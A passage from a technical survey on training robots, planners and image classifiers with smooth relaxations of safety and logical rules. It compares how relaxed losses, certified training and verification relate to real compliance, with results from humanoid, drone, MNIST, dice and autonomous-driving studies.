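where G is 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. G is the product of the indicators for the individual steps. The formula is the score-function estimator with G in place of the violation count, so it does not need the slope of any indicator. It raises the probability of every action in a safe run and ignores runs with a violation.

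This makes learning difficult for a policy that starts out unsafe. If each of the 100 steps is safe 95% of the time, a batch of 256 runs contains about 1.5 safe runs on average. About 22% of batches contain none and so give a gradient of zero. A per-step rule would still give different scores to a run with two violations and a run with ten. Chen and colleagues (2023) give an actor–critic version of the gradient and prove that it has lower variance.

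### Training a humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a single indicator of whether a run contains any violation tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives little feedback. The paper therefore uses a cost for each step, based on Paternain and colleagues' limit. This cost is 1 − δ/n for an unsafe step and −δ/n for a safe one, so the total over n steps is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and the probability that a run contains any violation is therefore also at most δ.

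They then smoothed the cost on the safe side of the limit. A safe step costs (δ/n)(e^(−h) − 1), where h measures the safety margin. This cost approaches −δ/n far from the limit and rises to 0 at the limit, where it still jumps to 1 − δ/n. The smoothed cost is never below the original one, so the guarantee still holds. In the humanoid tasks, δ was 10% and a full run had 500 steps, so the smoothing changes the cost of a step by at most 0.0002. For a policy that always stays right at the limit, this adds up to 0.1 over a full run, which uses up the entire allowance for violations.

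The guarantee is exact only if every step counts equally. Mestres and colleagues discounted costs by 1% per step, which worked better in practice, but a violation at the end of a 500-step run then counts for less than 1% of one at the start. To account for this, their theorem multiplies the bound on the probability that a run contains a violation by a factor that depends on the discount and the length of the run. Here the factor is about 30, so the bound rises from 10% to about 300%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by 30 would restore the 10% bound but make the rule much stricter.

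Their method needs no penalty weight. It first computes an ordinary PPO update, then checks the update's direction ξ against the condition

αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

where V is the estimated expected safety cost, ∇V is its gradient, and α and β are positive settings. If V is negative, the policy has room to spare and the update may use some of it. If V is positive, the update has to reduce the safety cost. When an update fails the check, the method replaces its direction with the closest one that passes.

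Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. The rules included keeping the robot's base at least 0.4 m high while squatting and its base and head no higher than 0.2 m while crawling. They tested against the original rules by measuring the share of runs with at least one violation. In all three tasks, their method led to violations in a smaller share of runs than PPO trained on the task reward alone. In the squatting task, it was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned a similar reward.

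PPO with a fixed penalty matched the new method on squatting when the penalty weight was right, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks. When a Crazyflie drone had to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles, PPO with penalties earned about the same task reward as the new method but broke the safety rule more often, and heavier penalties made its training unstable. The new method's policies also worked on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

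These results are evidence that the method works in practice, but the paper's guarantees do not cover them. One theorem limits violations throughout training if each update uses enough runs. For a network with 200,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, a permitted error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of exceeding it, the theorem requires about 730 million runs per update. For squatting and crawling, Mestres and colleagues used 4,096 parallel simulations and took 24 steps from each per update.

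## When a low relaxed loss guarantees compliance

A low relaxed loss guarantees few violations if the relaxation is never below the indicator. Suppose a relaxation ψ satisfies ψ(z) ≥ 1{z > 0} for every margin z. Averaging both sides over the same cases gives

mean of ψ(z) ≥ violation rate.

If the relaxed loss is never negative and is at least 1 whenever a case breaks the rule, its mean is at least the fraction of cases that break the rule. A mean of 0.03 therefore guarantees that at most 3% of the cases do. Cao and Zavala (2020) use this inequality in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* to solve optimisation problems that limit the probability of a violation.

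The plain sigmoid does not meet the condition, because it is only just above 0.5 for a violation of a few millimetres. Suppose a robot breaks the clearance rule by a few millimetres on 8% of its passes and stays well clear on the rest. At T = 10 cm, the mean sigmoid is about 0.04, so the robot would appear to meet a 5% limit. *Data to Controller for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) uses a plain sigmoid to approximate the probability that a controller meets its constraints. This estimate can be too high or too low, so it does not bound the true probability.

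The violation rate is at most twice the mean sigmoid, because the sigmoid is at least one half on every violation and doubling it gives at least 1. For the robot that passes a person at five measured moments, the mean sigmoid at T = 10 cm is 0.38, so the bound is 76%. The true rate is 40%.

Whenever the mean reaches 0.5, the bound is 100% and gives no information. This can happen even when the rule is never broken. The table shows the bound for a robot that always stays 1.5 m from people, 30 cm more than the rule requires.

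| Temperature | Mean sigmoid | Bound on the violation rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.002 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 cm | 0.047 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 30 cm | 0.27 | 54% | 0% |
| 1 m | 0.43 | 85% | 0% |

### Tighter bounds

Lowering the temperature does not remove the factor of two. At T = 2 cm, the five-moment robot's relaxed count is 2.00, which matches the true count, but the bound is still 4.

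Shifting the sigmoid does reduce the factor. If training uses σ((z + δ)/T), the curve starts to rise before the robot reaches the limit, and on every violation it is at least σ(δ/T). Dividing by that value gives

violation count ≤ (1 + e^(−δ/T)) × Σ σ((zᵢ + δ)/T).

With T = 2 cm and δ = 5 cm, the sum for the robot is 2.08 and the factor is 1.08, so the bound is 2.25. The count is a whole number, so it is at most 2, which is the true value. Cao and Zavala's basic curve is this shifted sigmoid in a different notation.

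The drawback is that the relaxation counts compliant cases within δ of the limit almost as violations. Cao and Zavala warn that if the curve is too gradual, there may be no solution that passes the relaxed test, and if it is too sharp, the optimiser has numerical problems. They therefore sharpen the curve in stages, as in annealing.

The shape of the relaxation can decide whether a compliant system passes. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022) gives an example with four possible margins, −5, −2.67, −0.33 and 2, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Only the last is a violation, so the violation rate is 2%, below the limit of 5%. A hinge, max(0, 1 + 3z), where z is the margin, equals 7 at the violation. Its mean is 0.14, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the system fails. No other slope brings the hinge's mean below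 about 0.105. A shifted sigmoid has a mean of 0.037, so the system passes.

The hinge has the advantage of being convex, but *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes the standard constraint based on it as often quite conservative in practice. Wang and colleagues had little reason to prefer a convex curve, because their collision rule and the car's equations of motion already made the problem non-convex.

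No car collided in 350 simulated lane changes that used the sigmoid bound. This is weak evidence for the bound itself, because the runs included versions of the controller that assumed the other driver would always brake or would never brake, and those versions also avoided every collision.

### Rules about a difference between two rates

These bounds work for a single rate because overstating the violation rate is harmless, since the true rate is even lower. But when a rule limits the difference between two rates, overstating one of them can hide a violation.

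Suppose a rule forbids a robot from coming too close to wheelchair users more often than to other pedestrians. The robot intrudes by 50 cm on half of the wheelchair users and clears the limit by 50 cm for the other half. It passes everyone else exactly at the 1.2 m limit, which the rule allows. The mean sigmoid is 0.5 for both groups at any temperature, so the relaxed gap is 0, but the true gap is 50 percentage points. The relaxation's errors cancel out among the wheelchair users but average 0.5 among the other pedestrians.

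Pairing an upper bound on one group's violation rate with a lower bound on the other's is as loose for the sigmoid as it was for the hinge. If m is a group's mean sigmoid, its violation rate lies between 2m − 1 and 2m, so the true gap between groups A and B is at most 1 + 2(m_A − m_B). When the relaxed gap is 0, this bound is 1, which every possible gap satisfies.

### Leaving a safety margin

If an engineer knows the maximum approximation error, tightening the target by that amount restores the guarantee. Suppose a planner's smooth formula for the closest distance to a person is never wrong by more than 5 cm. Requiring a smoothed distance of at least 1.25 m then ensures a true distance of at least 1.2 m.

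The same method works for temporal formulas. In the charging-dock example, with 100 steps and k = 10, the log-sum-exp maximum gave a score of 0.26 to a robot that never came close enough. The approximation's error is at most 0.46, so requiring a score above 0.46 rules out such false successes.

It also makes the task much harder. If the robot spends the other 99 steps 0.7 m away, it has to come within about 5 cm of the dock instead of 50 cm. Raising k to 50 reduces the required score to 0.09, so the robot only has to come within about 41 cm. But a larger k concentrates the gradient on fewer steps.

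For the smooth "or" in Quantitative Linear Logic, Capucci and colleagues show that the smoothing error is at most ln(2)/p, or 0.14 at p = 5. Requiring a score of −0.14 or less would have caught the robot that passed with −0.04 despite being 10 cm too close and 0.1 m/s too fast. When one "or" contains another, their errors can add up, so long formulas need larger margins.

### From a low loss to a compliant system

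A bound on the relaxed loss is only part of what an engineer needs. Four things have to be true before a training run produces a real system that obeys the rule:

1. A low relaxed loss implies that the original rule holds.
2. Training reaches a low relaxed loss.
3. The rule also holds in cases outside the training data.
4. The real system behaves like the one in training.

A relaxation can fail to imply the original rule because it measures something slightly different. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that training an image classifier for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another. Suppose training ensures that small changes to an image never move any class probability by more than 0.02. A classifier that gives "pedestrian" 0.505 and "cyclist" 0.495 can satisfy this and still break a rule that its answer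 must stay the same, because moving 0.01 of probability from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" changes the answer.

Training can also fail to reach a low loss even when a compliant solution exists. Suppose a person stands in a corridor with 1.0 m of room on the left and 1.4 m on the right. If a robot's path starts on the left, training moves the path to the left wall, where it is still 20 cm too close to the person. To reach the compliant path on the right, it would first have to move closer to the person, which raises the loss. This failure is at least detectable because the loss stays high.

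Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Art*, train networks with a "correctness loss" that is zero only if the network is provably safe. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) points out that nothing guarantees training will bring that loss to zero. It instead proposes correcting unsafe outputs while the network runs, so safety does not depend on how well training went.

A common test for such methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One rule is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. After standard training, 36 of the 45 networks broke at least one safety rule.

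A model that follows a rule on its training data may still break it on other inputs. A robot may keep its distance from a person at every position in the training data and still drive too close when someone stands between two of those positions. Flinkow and colleagues train on the worst case within a range of inputs, but they look for it by gradient search, which can miss a violation, so a low loss does not prove that none exists.

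Testing on new cases can only put an upper bound on the violation rate. If a robot completes 300 independent new runs without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that its violation rate in similar conditions is below 1%. Ruling out violations requires a proof that covers every case.

Even a proof can fail to carry over to the real system. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, stress that networks usually run inside larger programs. Suppose an engineer proves that a robot's network is safe when it receives distances in metres, but the surrounding program supplies them in feet. The proof is still correct, but a person 1 m away appears to be 3.3 m away, and the robot does not slow down.

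Rounding can cause a similar failure because it makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour. All the verification tools they tested were vulnerable. The researchers designed these networks to deceive the tools, so the result does not show how often rounding causes trouble in ordinary networks.

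### What a loss above zero means

Capucci and colleagues object that DL2's guarantee applies only at a loss of exactly 0, which training never reaches. The guarantee also does not explain why reducing a loss from 0.5 to 0.1 should bring a network closer to satisfying the rule.

A loss built from max(0, z), where z is positive only when a case breaks the rule, is exactly 0 for any case that complies. But the average over thousands of cases is 0 only if every one of them complies, and competing goals such as a short travel time often keep training from reaching that point.

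The *quantitative adequacy theorem* gives every value of a QLL loss a logical meaning. A rule's degree of satisfaction is e^(−loss), so a loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1, and a loss of 3 to about 0.05. The theorem states that this degree equals the validity of the best available proof of the rule that starts from the network's actual outputs. Lowering the loss therefore always strengthens the best proof.

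The degree of satisfaction is not a probability, and it can depend on the units. The robot that was 0.5 m too close and 1.0 m/s too fast had a QLL loss of about 0.48 for the person-and-speed rule, which gives a degree of 0.62. Measuring distance in centimetres changes the loss to 1.0 and the degree to 0.37, although the robot's behaviour is the same.

The theorem covers only *propositional* specifications, which combine a finite number of statements with "and", "or" and "not". Such a specification can describe a network's outputs for one input. The theorem does not cover rules that must hold for every input in a continuous range, and training on those rules still has to use gradient search to look for the worst input.

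A regulator or user would ask whether the robot obeyed the rule. At finite hardness, the theorem's yes-or-no version counts a rule as satisfied if its degree is above 0. Since e^(−loss) is above 0 for every finite loss, a robot with a loss of 100 would pass.

At infinite hardness, the standard is a degree of at least 1, which means a loss of 0 or less. This matches the ordinary meaning of compliance, but it uses the exact minimum and maximum, which pass gradients to only one condition at a time. Capucci and colleagues suggest training with the soft version and testing with the hard one. This is sensible, but the answer to the regulator's question then comes from checking the original rule after training. The theorem gives a reason to expect training to help, but it doesn't prove that training has succeeded.

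### Certified training

*Certified training* aims to prove that a model complies with a rule for every input in a range. For an image classifier, the range is usually a small box around each image, containing every version in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Computing the exact worst-case loss in the box is usually impractical, so training minimises an upper bound on it.

Most current methods compute the bound with *interval bound propagation*. This tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network could take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer that computes Wx + b turns these into

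μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation function, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval. Backpropagation can differentiate these steps, so training can tighten the bounds.

Suppose a robot's distance reading x may be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 m, and a small network computes its speed in two stages:

1. It computes h₁ = x − 1, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and h₂ = 2x − 2, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
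2. It sets the speed to h₂ − h₁ metres per second.

The speed interval runs from 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 m/s. If the limit is 0.9 m/s, this proves the robot obeys it for every reading in the range, including readings that never appeared in training.

If the limit is 0.7 m/s, the proof fails even though the robot complies. The speed simplifies to x − 1, which never exceeds 0.6 m/s. The calculation combines the highest h₂ with the lowest h₁, but these cannot occur together. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that ignoring such dependencies loosens the bounds from layer to layer.

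An upper bound on the worst-case loss guarantees compliance if its final value is low enough to rule out a violation. Reducing the bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss itself. For example, the bound could fall from 5 to 3 while the true worst case rises from 1 to 2. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) is therefore not strictly correct in stating that minimising the upper bound provably reduces the worst-case loss.

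Many of the best methods train on a loss that is not a true upper bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared four main methods on standard image datasets. When images could change only slightly, the two best were SABR, which computes intervals for only part of each box, and MTL-IBP, which mixes the upper bound with the loss on the worst image that a gradient search finds. Under either method, a low training loss does not prove that the network complies, so a separate program has to verify the network after training.

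Certified networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than conventional ones. Kaulen and colleagues also found that progress had stalled for larger changes to the images, where older methods were still competitive. Researchers had commonly chosen training settings using the test images, which made the results look better than they would be on new data. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison.

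The proof covers only the boxes that the engineer checks. If a classifier passes for 60% of test images, it gives the right answer throughout the boxes around those images, but the proof doesn't cover a new photograph outside them. An engineer can also certify rules about the outputs for fixed ranges of inputs, like those for ACAS Xu. To estimate a violation rate across a population, or a difference between two groups' rates, the engineer still needs a representative sample.

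Distance and collision rules need bounds on the robot's motion as well as on its controller. Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers to be provably safe for a limited number of steps and gradually increased that number. On five control problems, they proved safety for up to about ten times as long as earlier methods had. The proofs apply to a neural network model of how the system moves, so an error in that model could still lead to a collision.

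Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. Their bounds track some dependencies that plain intervals ignore. Training penalises the size of the region, which favours controllers and motion models that give tighter predictions. Shen and Chou used the method to plan the motion of a simulated quadrotor and of a real robot pushing a T-shaped object. The guarantee assumes that the motion model is right and that disturbances stay within a set limit, so a gust of wind above that limit could carry the quadrotor outside the predicted region.

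## Compliance measured after training on a relaxation

Bounds on the relaxed loss are often too loose to settle whether a trained system complies, so engineers also check the original rule after training. There are three main ways to do this, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Held-out cases.* The engineer runs the system on cases that training did not use and counts the violations. This estimates how often the system breaks the rule in ordinary use.
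2. *Adversarial search.* A program starts from a held-out case and changes the input within a permitted range, following a gradient towards a violation. If it finds one, the system breaks the rule. If it finds none, a violation may still exist.
3. *Exhaustive verification.* A program tries to prove that the rule holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that breaks it. It may also run out of time.

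The share of cases that comply throughout their range is at least the share the verifier proves compliant and at most the share in which the search finds no violation.

Random tests can miss violations that a search finds easily. Suppose a classifier's score depends equally strongly on each of an image's 784 pixels, rising with some and falling with others. The worst change moves every pixel in its harmful direction. In a random change, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves only about 2% as far.

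The range can be a small box around each case or, for a controller with a few sensors, every reading to which the rule applies. Flinkow and colleagues allow both in their 2025 training framework, which they tried on a drone controller.

### Image classifiers trained on logical rules

In their 2026 paper on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues applied all three checks to the same networks. They trained small image classifiers on a mixture of the usual prediction loss and a rule's loss, weighted to keep the two gradients in a fixed proportion. During training, they used a gradient search to look for the worst input near each image. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and limited the verifier to 30 seconds per test image.

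One rule concerned Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of fashion images. If an image shows clothing, the score for its true class must be higher than the score for every kind of footwear, and if it shows footwear, higher than the score for every kind of clothing. The classifier may confuse a shirt with a coat but not with a sandal. The rule must still hold when the pixels are changed, as long as none changes by more than 0.1.

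The table shows the percentage of cases that passed each check. "Own search" uses the loss each network was trained with, and "QLL search" uses the QLL loss for every network. "Temporal logic" is Varnai and Dimarogonas's smooth score.

| Training | Accuracy | Random changes | Own search | QLL search | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.4 | 99.9 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
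| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Temporal logic | 87.2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |

Testing with random changes could not distinguish any of these networks, including those trained without the rule. DL2's own search found a violation for only 0.2% of images, but the verifier found one for about 32%. The verifier was run on a random subset of the test images, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but sampling cannot explain such a large difference.

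The undecided cases do not change the ranking. Even if all of them complied, DL2 would reach 67.6%, below the 87.2% that the verifier proved for QLL.

The 19.0% for networks trained without the rule probably overstates their compliance. All five runs gave the same figure, and about a fifth of the dataset shows trousers or bags, which the rule does not mention. If the verifier passed those images automatically, these networks may have satisfied the rule on none of the others. Networks trained with DL2 would then have satisfied it on about 15% of the images it covers, and those trained with QLL on about 84%.

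The next rule required the true class of each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to keep the highest score when pixels changed by up to 0.2. Yager logic is a fuzzy logic between Łukasiewicz logic and Gödel logic.

| Training | Accuracy | Own search | QLL search | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
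| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Temporal logic | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The four fuzzy logics rank best and QLL ranks worst when each is tested with its own attacks, but verification reverses this order. Networks trained with the fuzzy logics withstood more than 92% of these attacks, yet the verifier found a violation near almost every image.

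QLL's result had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. The same networks did much better over half the range, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. There, the verifier proved the rule for 88.2% of images with QLL, compared with 38.6% with DL2 and none with the fuzzy logics. Engineers who need compliance over a certain range may therefore get better results by training on a wider one.

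### How a search misses violations

Suppose a classifier's lead, the true class's score minus the highest other score, falls steadily from 2 at the original image to −1 at the edge of the permitted range. The DL2 loss, max(0, −lead), is 0 for the first two-thirds of the way, so its gradient is also 0 and a search that starts there doesn't move. The signed loss, −lead, rises steadily from −2 to 1, so the same search reaches the violation.

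Starting from several random points helps only if one of them already breaks the rule, which is unlikely when random changes mostly cancel out. The fuzzy losses have the same weakness.

The flat loss hinders training as well as testing. Training used the same kind of search to find violations, so those it missed never contributed to the loss. This probably explains why the fuzzy-logic networks were almost as easy to attack as those trained without the rule. These results do not cover Fischer and colleagues' original DL2 search, which avoids the flat loss.

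A simpler rule requires only that the true class's score stay above a fixed threshold. Because this rule contains no "and" or "or", QLL and the temporal-logic score have identical losses, and comparing them with DL2 isolates the benefit of a signed loss. Both reached 93.4% verified on MNIST, compared with 24.2% for DL2, and 99.0% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 15.2% for DL2.

A signed loss is not enough for rules with several conditions. The temporal-logic score is also signed, but the search that used it missed many violations in both tables. Flinkow and colleagues found that the score's gradient can point in quite a different direction from the gradient of the exact maximum, while QLL's gradient stays closer.

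The experiments do not separate all the possible causes. For example, none of the networks trained on the DL2 loss used a QLL search to find the bad inputs. The networks and datasets were also small, and Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing time, while training took less than four.

### The dice rule

The hardest rule concerned 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Opposite faces can't both be visible, so the classifier's answer must include exactly one face from each opposite pair. The rule had to hold even when each colour value changed by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255.

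Verified compliance was low with every logic. After training with DL2 or the fuzzy logics, each logic's own search found no violation on 86% to 92% of images, but the verifier proved the rule for only 3% to 6%, no better than the 6.2% for training without the rule. The verified share was 10.6% with the temporal-logic score and 14.7% with QLL. The test set had only 68 images, so QLL's result is about ten images per run.

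A weaker version of the rule only forbids predicting both faces in a pair. On that version, QLL reached 82.9% and the temporal-logic score 82.4% at their best settings, while DL2 and the fuzzy logics stayed below 14%. The small dataset therefore cannot fully explain the poor results on the full rule. A network can satisfy the weaker rule by giving both faces low scores, but the full rule requires it to keep one score above the threshold and the other below it for every permitted change.

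### Robot tasks with deadlines

Researchers usually test a robot policy with the first of the three checks. They run the policy from new starting positions and count how often the whole trajectory satisfies the temporal formula.

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) compared training by differentiable robustness with a reinforcement learning method. The gradient-based version ran a policy through a simulator, computed a smoothed robustness score and backpropagated through the whole run. They used five simulated systems, ten tasks per system and seven random seeds, with 512 starting positions per test.

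Training through robustness worked well on a seven-joint arm. It also kept its performance on a simple moving point when the task grew from 50 steps to 1,000, so trajectory length alone did not make it fail. It did much worse on a quadrotor and failed completely on Ant, the four-legged robot. Meng and colleagues suggest that the simulator's approximate gradients for Ant did not match the real, non-differentiable motion.

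The TGPO method chooses a time for each part of the task before the robot moves. For example, "reach A and B within 160 steps" might become "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". The robot then gets a graded reward for approaching its current goal, bonuses for completing parts of the task and a penalty for entering forbidden areas. PPO trains the policy on these rewards. A learned value function estimates which timetable is most likely to succeed.

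TGPO satisfied the formulas in 87.5% of tests with the moving point, 86.5% with the quadrotor and 61.6% with Ant. The other methods had one advantage in this comparison, because they got ten attempts from each starting position and only the attempt with the highest robustness counted, while TGPO got a single attempt.

Most of TGPO's advantage came from its graded rewards and its memory of the task. On the moving-point tasks, using robustness at the end of the run as the only reward gave a success rate of 11.7%. Adding the penalty for forbidden areas raised it to 46.9%, and adding the distance reward raised it to 84.6%. Then removing the policy's record of completed goals cut success to 47.5%, and removing its clock as well cut it to 11.4%. PPO did not differentiate the robustness score, so the 11.7% does not measure how well training on that score's gradient works.

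TGPO does not handle rules that contain "or" or that require a goal to recur forever. Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five adjustable times.

### Satisfaction rates and robustness scores

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, use an automaton to track what the robot has done and how much time remains. The automaton gives a reward at each step based on that progress. Its state is part of the policy's input, so the policy does not need a memory of the whole trajectory.

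They tested a smooth version, which treats each threshold as uncertain and gives partial credit near it, and a discrete version, which applies the threshold exactly. Both versions used PPO, so neither needed the rule's gradient. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of smoothing on the reward, apart from its use in backpropagation.

The full task used a single robot position, x, which had to go above 3 and then below −3, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit, and always stay between −6 and 6. An easier version left out the 30-step deadline. The tests covered five simulated systems, from CartPole to a robotic hand, with five seeds and 100 evaluation runs at a time.

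| Method | Satisfaction, easier task | Satisfaction, full task | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth reward machine | Reached 100% | At or near the best possible | Usually highest |
| Discrete reward machine | Reached 100% | At or near the best possible | Usually lower than the smooth version |
| Robustness as reward, with past observations | Lower, except on one robotic arm | Much lower than on the easier task | Usually lower than the smooth version |

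Smoothing barely changed how often the policies satisfied the rule, but it gave them larger safety margins. This may be because the smoothed rule gives full credit only with a margin that the original rule does not require. Credit for going above 3 starts at 3 and becomes full only at 4, and the penalty for leaving the safe zone starts at 5, one unit before the limit.

Ranking policies by average robustness alone can favor one that breaks the rule more often. Suppose one policy satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1.5 in half its runs and breaks it in the rest, while another always satisfies it with a robustness of 0.5. Bozkurt and colleagues count negative scores as zero in their averages, so the first policy would score 0.75 and the second 0.5, even though their satisfaction rates are 50% and 100%.

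### A driving planner with 25 rules

An untrained planner can have the same mismatch between smooth formulas and the original rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes W-SQP, a planner that solves an optimisation problem ten times a second to plan the next three seconds of driving. It represents nine families of rules as smooth or nearly smooth constraints. The planner can violate these constraints, but the penalties are far higher for safety than for comfort.

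A separate evaluator then checks 25 yes-or-no rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the planner in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic and compared it with a replay of the human driver. For some of the rules, the table gives the percentage of time steps without a violation.

| Rule | Has a surrogate? | Human replay | W-SQP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from other vehicles | Yes | 98.0 | 98.5 | +0.5 |
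| Keeping off non-traversable surfaces | Yes | 100.0 | 97.1 | −2.9 |
| Staying on drivable surfaces | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | −2.1 |
| Speed limit | Yes | 99.5 | 97.3 | −2.3 |
| Following distance | Yes | 85.9 | 88.5 | +2.6 |
| Sudden changes in acceleration | Yes | 96.3 | 92.6 | −3.7 |
| Clearance at the sides | No | 55.0 | 56.9 | +1.9 |
| Keeping out of bike lanes | No | 99.0 | 98.1 | −1.0 |
| Stop signs | No | 99.1 | 98.8 | −0.3 |
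| Yielding at crosswalks | No | 93.5 | 93.9 | +0.4 |

Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's average score was only 0.04 points below the human's, because gains on some rules offset losses on road boundaries and speed. The three largest safety losses occurred almost entirely in the half of the scenarios where the planner's path differed most from the human's.

All three of those rules had surrogates, so missing surrogates did not cause the worst safety results. The paper says that 12 of the 25 rules have no surrogate, but its table matches surrogates to only 11 rules, which leaves 14 without one. Good scores on these rules may be weak evidence that the planner follows them, because the score counts steps where a rule does not apply as compliant. If a stop-sign rule applies in 2% of steps and a car breaks it in half of those, the car still scores 99%.

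The surrogates also measure different things from the evaluator. The collision surrogate requires 3 m between the centres of two vehicles, while the evaluator requires about 0.6 m between their corners. Two 4.5 m long cars, one behind the other with their centres 3 m apart, would satisfy the surrogate while overlapping by 1.5 m. Two 2 m wide cars side by side with their centres 2.8 m apart would violate the surrogate but satisfy the evaluator.

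Hajieghrary and colleagues say they will examine this mismatch directly, but the closest result they report is how often the planner violated each surrogate. It did so in 2.5% of steps for collisions, 4.9% for road edges, 1.6% for speed and about 17% for the route. These figures do not measure how often a step satisfied the surrogate but failed the evaluator.

The evaluator tolerates speeds up to 0.8 m/s above the limit and the surrogate tolerates no excess, so the surrogate should have recorded more speed violations. Instead, the surrogate recorded violations in 1.6% of steps and the evaluator recorded them in about 2.7%. The two may have used different speed limits or different sets of steps, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

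Small violations also remain because the planner uses quadratic penalties, which are almost zero near the limit. The priorities still helped, since the average loss on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points when all the rules had the same weight.

### Causes of failure

The failures have different causes and need different remedies. The table also includes two earlier cases: the drone that hovered near a gate, and the classifiers that satisfied a relaxed fairness rule while treating groups unequally.

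| Cause | Examples | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxation measures something else | The hovering drone, the unfair classifiers, W-SQP's distance between centres | The relaxed score is good, but the same cases break the original rule |
| The search gets a flat or misleading gradient | DL2 and fuzzy logics on MNIST | A search with another loss finds many more violations |
| The simulator's gradient is wrong | Training Ant through robustness | Training stalls, but a method without simulator gradients succeeds |
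| The policy lacks information | TGPO without a clock or a record of completed goals | Adding the information helps while the reward stays the same |
| Other goals outweigh the rule | W-SQP at road edges | The relaxed rule is also broken |
| The loss leaves out the rule | Stop signs in W-SQP | The result depends heavily on which cases the test includes |

As with the hovering drone, lowering the temperature would not fix W-SQP's collision rule, because it would only sharpen the test of the distance between centres, which is the wrong test.

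### Where training on a relaxation worked

Flinkow and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of success, because they verified the original rule rather than relying on the relaxed loss. The table shows the best result for each rule, with accuracy in brackets.

| Rule | Data | No rule in training | Best relaxation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clothing from footwear | Fashion-MNIST | 19.0% (87.4%) | 97.4% (84.4%) | QLL, p = 1 |
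| Keep the true score above a threshold | MNIST | 2.0% (97.6%) | 93.4% (97.5%) | QLL or temporal logic |
| Keep the true score above a threshold | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0% (87.4%) | 99.0% (86.7%) | QLL or temporal logic |
| Never predict two opposite faces | Dice | 12.4% (83.8%) | 82.9% (84.1%) | QLL, p = 2 |
| Keep the true class highest | MNIST | 0.0% (97.6%) | 46.0% (96.1%) | QLL, p = 5 |

Accuracy changed by 1.5 points or less on four of the five rules and fell by three points on the clothing rule. Choosing the best setting from the test results makes some of these figures slightly optimistic, but the improvements are far larger than the differences between settings.

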